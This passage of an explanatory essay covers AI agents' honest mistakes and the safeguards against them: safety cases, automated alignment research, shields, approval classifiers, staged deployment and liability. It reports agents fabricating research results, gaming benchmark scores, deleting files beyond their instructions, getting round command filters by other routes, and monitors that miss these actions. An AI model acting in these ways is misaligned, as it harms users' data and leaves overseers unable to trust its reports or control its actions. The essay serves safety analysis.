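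The warning also shows that people can recognise such a danger in time through analysis alone. Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* put the technology 10 to 30 years away. A well-read AI system might notice a similar danger sooner than a specialist would. But people have this much time partly because the work is slow and expensive, and automated research could speed it up. An agent that found a quicker route might hand its design to a laboratory before anyone consulted an ecologist.

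### Castle Bravo

Researchers can also misjudge a danger they have studied closely. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen device called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* reports that it yielded 15 megatons, while the planners had expected 6. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the designers had not realised how much the fuel would contribute.

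Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, report that the bomb's designers had calculated 15 megatons as an upper limit on its yield, and that the test's scientists based their plans for protecting people on that maximum. Fallout still exposed about 665 islanders to excessive radiation. They conclude that the fallout would have reached inhabited atolls even at the expected yield.

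The planners wrongly believed that such a large explosion would carry much of its debris into the stratosphere, where it would stay until it was far less radioactive. A 10.4-megaton test in 1952 seemed to support this, because monitors found only traces of fallout outside the exclusion zone. But the monitors had accounted for only about 5% of the debris, and the planners inferred that the missing 95% had stayed aloft.

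The planners did add safety margins for Bravo. They allowed for 12 hours of significant fallout instead of 6, included smaller particles and widened the area at risk. These margins would have covered a modest error in their figures, but not an error in the theory behind them.

Testing gave Bravo's designers little help because the trial that exposed the error was also the accident. By the calculation behind the 3/n rule, one clean trial rules out only failure rates above 95%, and the 1952 test was hardly clean because most of the debris was missing. After Bravo, people could still correct the theory before the next test. With a mirror bacterium, researchers would have to judge the danger from theory, simulations and tests of harmless parts, and if they underestimated it, they might not be able to correct their mistake after a release.

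### Safety cases for AI systems

Developers face a similar problem when they decide whether to deploy an AI system much more capable than earlier ones. They cannot find out whether it would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance to, so they need a convincing argument beforehand that it is safe. One such argument is a safety case, which uses evidence to show that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. Shah and colleagues take their definition of a safety case from a British defence standard.

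A safety case for the grid agent might be that it cannot cause a long blackout because it has no access to relay settings and operators can disconnect it within a minute. Each of those two reasons would need its own evidence, and someone would also have to show that together they rule out a long blackout.

DeepMind's researchers expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work in AI safety, because people alone could not keep up with AI's progress. Agents would then produce much of the evidence about whether their successors were safe.

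### How honest research could mislead people

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this plan could end in catastrophe even if no agent tries to sabotage the research. The researchers, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, describe how it could happen:

1. Developers start with research agents that are not scheming, meaning that they do not covertly pursue a hidden goal.
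2. The agents investigate whether a more capable successor will scheme. Nobody can safely measure this directly, so the agents use substitutes such as honesty tests and judge how much the results reveal about the successor.
3. People are systematically bad at checking such judgements. Agents that learn from human approval therefore make errors that people fail to notice.
4. Someone combines the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the chance that the successor is not scheming. A safety case is one form this can take.
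5. The assessment is convincing and wrong, and people deploy a misaligned successor.

Human researchers make errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to find, for several reasons:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss.
- Agents make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model what the test is for.
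- Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make correlated errors.
- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.
- Arguments about superhuman systems may be too difficult for any person to follow.

The last reason is the most speculative. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that people can catch many of today's errors fairly easily, and they worry more about the harder research that agents will do later.

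An assessment can be wrong even if each paper behind it is sound. Suppose the successor has a 50% chance of scheming, and each of ten papers halves the odds that it is. If the papers are independent, they reduce the chance to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly 50 times higher.

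In most sciences, later work would eventually expose mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and gave up the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. The mistake did no great harm in the meantime. In AI safety research, however, a wrong assessment may come to light only after people have deployed the dangerous system.

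### When a mistake releases a misaligned system

In this scenario, the research agents make an honest mistake and a different system causes the final harm. This combines two of DeepMind's risk areas, and Shah and colleagues recommend using the remedies for each area in such cases. Checking the research agents for hidden goals would not be enough, because they have none. The methods in DeepMind's plan for helping people check AI systems' work would be more useful.

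Research agents could contribute to a catastrophe without directly controlling anything dangerous, if their mistakes influence the decision to deploy a misaligned successor. Carlsmith worries less about ordinary accidents because their damage is passive and does not resist cleanup, but a misaligned successor might seek power and resist being switched off. Faulty safety research is therefore one of the few ways an honest mistake could end in human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

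The danger still depends on how often successors are misaligned, because a flawed assessment does no harm when it calls a safe successor safe. Suppose, for illustration, that one new generation in ten is misaligned and the assessments miss half of those. People would then have about a 5% chance of deploying a misaligned system in each generation, and about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten generations. If the assessments missed only 1 in 100 misaligned systems, the ten-generation chance would be about 1%. Not every misaligned system would be able to cause a catastrophe, or try to.

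### Errors in research by AI agents

Agents already make many errors when they work as researchers. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 15 open problems, most of them from scientists with ties to US national laboratories. The agents had to run experiments and write a paper on each problem. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

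GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six, Claude Opus 5.5 on four, and the other six agents on none. A paper had to satisfy every condition to pass. GPT-6 Astra graded the papers, including its own. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a different model grade 30 of the papers, and it passed twice as many of them as GPT-6 Astra had.

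Many of the false numbers look more like honest mistakes than inventions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measurement or run. A program that only checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misplaced numbers.

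Finding such errors requires records of how the agents did the work. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a test in which audits based on the manuscript alone were 53.7% accurate, barely better than guessing. With those records, accuracy rose to 81.5%.

Results from another automated research system, *FARS* (2026), are more encouraging. Reviewers flagged integrity problems in 39 of 140 papers (about 28%), concentrated in the weakest papers, which people would probably reject anyway. But reviewers can flag only the problems they notice, and Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about errors in convincing work.

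### Human error, replication and AI reviewers

Human research is also unreliable. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), large replication projects reproduced only 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. In a 2018 study of 204 computational papers published in *Science*, researchers could reproduce the results of only 26%. These figures and the integrity checks on agents measure different things, so they do not show whether people or agents are worse. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a fairer test. Agents would continue a completed research project without having seen its results, and researchers would compare them with the original researchers.

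Replication should be easier in AI safety than in psychology because another team can often rerun the code. Rerunning it would expose many numbers taken from the wrong run, but not an honesty test that fails to measure honesty, since every rerun would give the same misleading result. An independent check helps more if it measures something different. Before the Bravo nuclear test, for example, repeating the fallout calculation would have achieved little, but finding the missing debris from 1952 could have overturned the theory.

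AI reviewers can already find many errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Pooling helps because an error is caught if any one reviewer flags it, whereas a majority vote could dismiss an error that only one reviewer had found. Pooling may also produce many more false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

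*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 30 recent papers with 357 planted errors. The best systems caught about 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. Obvious errors were generally easier to detect than subtle ones.

These tests used errors with a known location and a clear answer. The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures. This is worrying for safety research because a safety case can fail by leaving out one important danger. Reviewers may also struggle with false claims that fit the rest of a paper. *VeriLoop* (2026) cites an audit of AI-written papers in which 21.2% of claims were fabricated and AI reviewers missed 86.2% of the fabrications.

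### Keeping to problems that people can measure

Another reply is to automate only the research that people can check. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) take this approach in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, citing Bowkis and colleagues' warning about harder tasks. Teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy, in small models. Benchmarks determined whether a method worked.

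The agents' methods reduced all ten problems, including on a benchmark for each that the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven problems for which 28 experienced human researchers had proposed ideas, the best agent method beat the best human one. The comparison favoured the agents because they could try about 150 methods, while the people could not revise theirs. Monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and those runs were excluded.

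An earlier Anthropic experiment shows why a good score may not be enough. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents looked for ways to help a strong model learn from a weaker teacher. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher and 1 if it reached its full ability. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days and the agents reached 0.97 in five more days, but that the results vanished in production. Anthropic also found that the agents kept gaming the score under any practical limit on how many answers they could submit.

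Chen and colleagues guarded against this by using several benchmarks for each problem, because training against only one produced methods that did not generalise. But people can write benchmarks only for failures they have thought of. A more capable system might fail in a new way, and a safety case based on the old benchmarks would not cover it.

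## Limiting authority, checking actions and deploying in stages

A mistake becomes a catastrophe only if an agent has dangerous authority, judges wrongly, acts before anyone stops it, and does damage that spreads or that nobody can undo. Reliably preventing any one of these would prevent the catastrophe. To guard against AI mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend making AI systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, deploying them in stages, and using shields, which are separate systems that check each proposed action for safety before it takes effect.

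### More capable systems

Greater capability makes wrong judgements less likely, but many failures also have causes outside the model. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including accidents, security flaws and attacks. The model was a cause in 168 reports, the software that carries out the agent's commands in 218, and the way users handled approval requests in 105.

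In 28 reports, the software had shortened the record of a long session and dropped an instruction from it. A better model alone would not have helped, because the instruction was no longer in the record. Making an agent more capable also does not limit its authority.

### Keeping agents out of dangerous settings

A ban removes the agent's authority, so it works no matter how often the agent makes mistakes. It is the most dependable of the four measures as long as people keep to it, but armed forces and companies under competitive pressure may not. A ban can also fail without anyone breaking it if operators routinely accept an agent's advice.

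Narrow permissions apply the same idea to ordinary work. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its access as if it were untrusted software. An agent that cleans up test environments would get credentials that work only there. If it mistook a live database for a test one, its command would fail.

The restriction has to cover a command's effect, not just its wording. Zhong and colleagues found that agents often got past filters that block particular commands. If a filter blocks the standard command for deleting files, for example, an agent can still delete a file with a line of Python, whereas a rule attached to the file itself would stop both methods.

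Tight restrictions also get in the way of legitimate work, and users respond by switching them off. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, suggests setting rules by risk, so that low-risk actions go ahead, risky ones need approval, and some are never allowed.

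### How a shield works

A shield accepts that the agent will sometimes judge wrongly and tries to stop the action before it does harm. Shah and colleagues' example is an AI system that controlled the cooling in several Google data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how it worked:

1. Every five minutes, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
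2. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence. From the rest, it chose those that would use the least energy while staying within safety limits set by the operators.
3. The control system at the data centre checked the chosen actions against its own limits before carrying them out.
4. If the AI broke a limit anyway, control switched automatically to a neutral state. The fixed rules that had run the cooling before were available as a backup, and operators could take over at any time.

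Suppose the limit is 27°C and the AI proposes switching off two chillers because it wrongly predicts that the temperature will stay at 26°C. If the local system calculates that the temperature would reach 28°C, it rejects the proposal and the chillers stay on, so the AI's mistake doesn't harm the servers. Gamble and Gao gave up some energy savings for this protection by keeping the AI within a narrower range than it could have used, but savings still averaged about 30%.

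Cooling is almost an ideal case. People can state the unsafe condition as a number, sensors can measure it, and the old rules provide a safe fallback. Where any of these is missing, a shield may fail:

- **The limit may be wrong.** If a power line was built to carry 100 megawatts but can now carry only 70, a shield that uses the original figure will approve a load of 90. The shield has the same false belief as the grid agent. A sensor on the line could correct it, but a second copy of the maintenance log could not.
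- **The fallback may come too late.** If servers overheat in five minutes and the chillers take ten to restart, a shield that waits until the temperature reaches the limit cannot protect them. It has to refuse any action that would leave too little time to recover.
- **Nobody may know what to forbid.** A laboratory could program a shield to reject known poisons, but before anyone had recognised the danger of mirror life, nobody would have thought to add it to the list.

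A military shield with a clear rule, such as never firing at an airliner, could still fail because its sensors cannot reliably identify airliners.

### Approval by people

Software work has few limits as simple as a temperature limit. Whether an agent should delete a folder depends on what the user wanted, so developers have usually relied on the user to approve risky actions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably safe. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object when they have something substantial to consider.

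An experiment gives better evidence of carelessness. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own data would probably do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing approval requests with an automated check.

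*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides independent evidence of this from real work. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period in the same projects. Some reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, but the drop in comments suggests they were also looking less closely.

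Asking a person more often can therefore make an agent less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes from a model of tired reviewers. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. If it asks about only the 20 most suspicious, which include eight of the dangerous ones, an alert reviewer who catches half of those eight will stop four. If it asks about all 1,000, a tired reviewer who catches 5% of the dangerous ones will most likely stop one or none.

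### Approval by an AI model

Since August 2026, Claude Code has used auto mode by default for most individual and team customers. In this mode, risky actions go to an AI classifier instead of the user. Anthropic designed the classifier mainly to catch agents that exceed their instructions or make "honest mistakes", such as mistaking a shared resource for a test one.

Its error rate depends heavily on the test. The last two rows of the table describe earlier versions.

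| Test | Checker | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | Paid testers | 86% |
| The same commands | Auto mode | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what Anthropic's staff wanted | Auto mode | 17% |
| 142 unauthorised actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | Auto mode | 81% |

The last result comes from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave an agent vague requests, such as cancelling "my stale job", in settings where other people's jobs had similar names. They warn against comparing their figure with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. But confusing one target with another is the kind of mistake that has destroyed real databases.

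Auto mode never checked 93 of the 253 changes the agent tried to make, because it allowed all edits to files inside the project, on the reasoning that users can review and reverse them. When the usual command for deleting stored data was missing, the agent often edited the file that listed the data instead. Among the changes it did check, auto mode missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

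In Anthropic's experiment, requiring a person's approval as well as that of auto mode's classifier would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to spot. Testers refused 137 of the 937 commands it blocked, but only six of the 116 it let through.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's reasoning or, in general, the results of its earlier commands. This prevents an agent's sincere but false explanation from affecting the classifier's decision. It also means the classifier may lack the fact that would expose the mistake. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that risky actions may get through if the user's intention is ambiguous or if the agent knows too little about its surroundings. The company has since given the classifier some of the missing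 facts, such as whether a project has unsaved changes before the agent runs a command that could discard them.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### Delays, drafts and backups

If nobody catches the mistake in time, people may still be able to undo it, but at present they often can't. Among the reports in Zhong and colleagues' study that gave the outcome, 40% described damage that was at least partly permanent, and another 29% described damage that took substantial effort to repair.

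A delay before a deletion becomes final gives the user time to notice a mistake. In 83% of the reports that covered this point, the user noticed the harm immediately, so even a short delay might have prevented many losses. The true share is probably lower, because people don't report damage they never discover. The agent is less likely to point out the harm. In 68% of the reports that described its reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

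Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that treats all of an agent's changes as a draft. The agent works as if the changes were real, but the original files stay as they were until the user accepts the draft, which the agent cannot do itself. After each command, YoloFS also shows the agent which files it has changed. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed less attention from the user.

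The user still has to review the draft and may do so carelessly, but reviewing one list of actual changes should be easier than judging hundreds of commands whose effects are unclear. Backups also need to be kept separate from the agent, as this separation saved the data at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club.

None of this helps with an action that can't first be made as a draft. Nobody can take back a password once it is sent or a missile once it is launched. A grid operator may have only seconds to reroute power, so a required delay could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent.

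### What self-driving cars show about deployment in stages

Under staged deployment, a developer begins where mistakes do little harm and extends the system's authority as people find and fix its faults. This limits the damage from early mistakes and makes later ones less likely. Self-driving cars are the most thorough test of this approach so far.

Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, with 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. These are the company's own figures, but Quartz (2026) reports that the research behind similar earlier figures passed peer review. Quartz also reports that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, so the comparison may not apply elsewhere.

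Serious faults still appeared late. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes at least eight times between October 1 and November 6, 2026. Waymo updated its software on November 6, but three more cars did the same within days. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall over similar incidents.

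California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's signals until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

Early stages will miss some faults of this kind. If a fault appears once in 10 million miles, a million-mile trial has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, but a fleet that drives 270 million miles will encounter it about 27 times. Fixing a fault can also take several attempts, as with the cars that passed stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of these violations happened after Waymo said it had installed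 a fix, and that federal investigators are examining whether the fix failed.

Staged deployment worked in the sense that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and the regulator could withdraw permission for freeways without stopping the whole service. But people learned about the faults only because cars made mistakes on public roads, so staged deployment protects much less against an error that is catastrophic the first time it happens. It may also miss errors that arise only when many agents act at once, as when Waymo's cars overwhelmed their remote staff during the San Francisco blackout.

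### Liability and insurance

Each of these safeguards costs money, takes time or causes inconvenience, so companies need a reason to use them. One reason is that they may have to pay for the damage an agent's mistakes cause.

In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) compare AI agents with people who act on someone else's behalf. The law gives human agents the authority stated in their instructions, plus whatever they reasonably understand to be necessary for the job. An agent who is told to spend at most $100 on a delivery but spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. An AI agent has no money and can't be deterred by penalties, so its user, the company that deployed it or its developer has to bear the loss.

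Responsibility is easiest to assign when a company's own system misleads a customer. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave about bereavement fares. Assigning responsibility is harder when several companies contribute to an accident, as PocketOS's dispute with its suppliers showed.

Liability is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $10 million on a safeguard that eliminated the risk.

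Insurance can spread ordinary losses but has trouble with simultaneous ones. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an agent will cause a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in an average year and more than $20 million only about once in 600 years. If all the companies use the same agent and a single fault affects them all, the average yearly payout is the same, but once in 1,000 years the insurer owes $10 billion.

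Insurers generally handle such risks by limiting what they pay for any one event, excluding some events, or buying cover from other insurers. Limits and exclusions leave customers with the uncovered losses, and buying cover works only if the other insurers are not exposed to the same fault. Failures at large technology suppliers already produce big claims. In November 2026, Claims Journal put insured losses from one Microsoft outage at $100 million to $700 million.

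Insurers could also encourage care by charging less for agents with narrow permissions and separate backups. To set those prices, they need to know how often agents cause losses. Waymo can provide crashes per mile and has worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on its safety research, but most companies that use agents have no comparable record.

### Rules in force and proposed

Laws could require safeguards that liability and insurance fail to encourage. The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in running the electricity supply, and requires that people be able to oversee it. But The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. Companies can give agents a good deal of authority before those duties apply.

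The United States has no general law of this kind. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The liability rule would probably cover many honest mistakes, since they are unintended by definition. It might help a car rental customer whose booking disappeared, but not a programmer whose agent wiped the programmer's own drive. It would also give developers a stronger reason to improve their models and automated checks. But a utility decides whether to let an agent change its relay settings, and it would have less reason to refuse if the developer alone had to pay for a resulting blackout.
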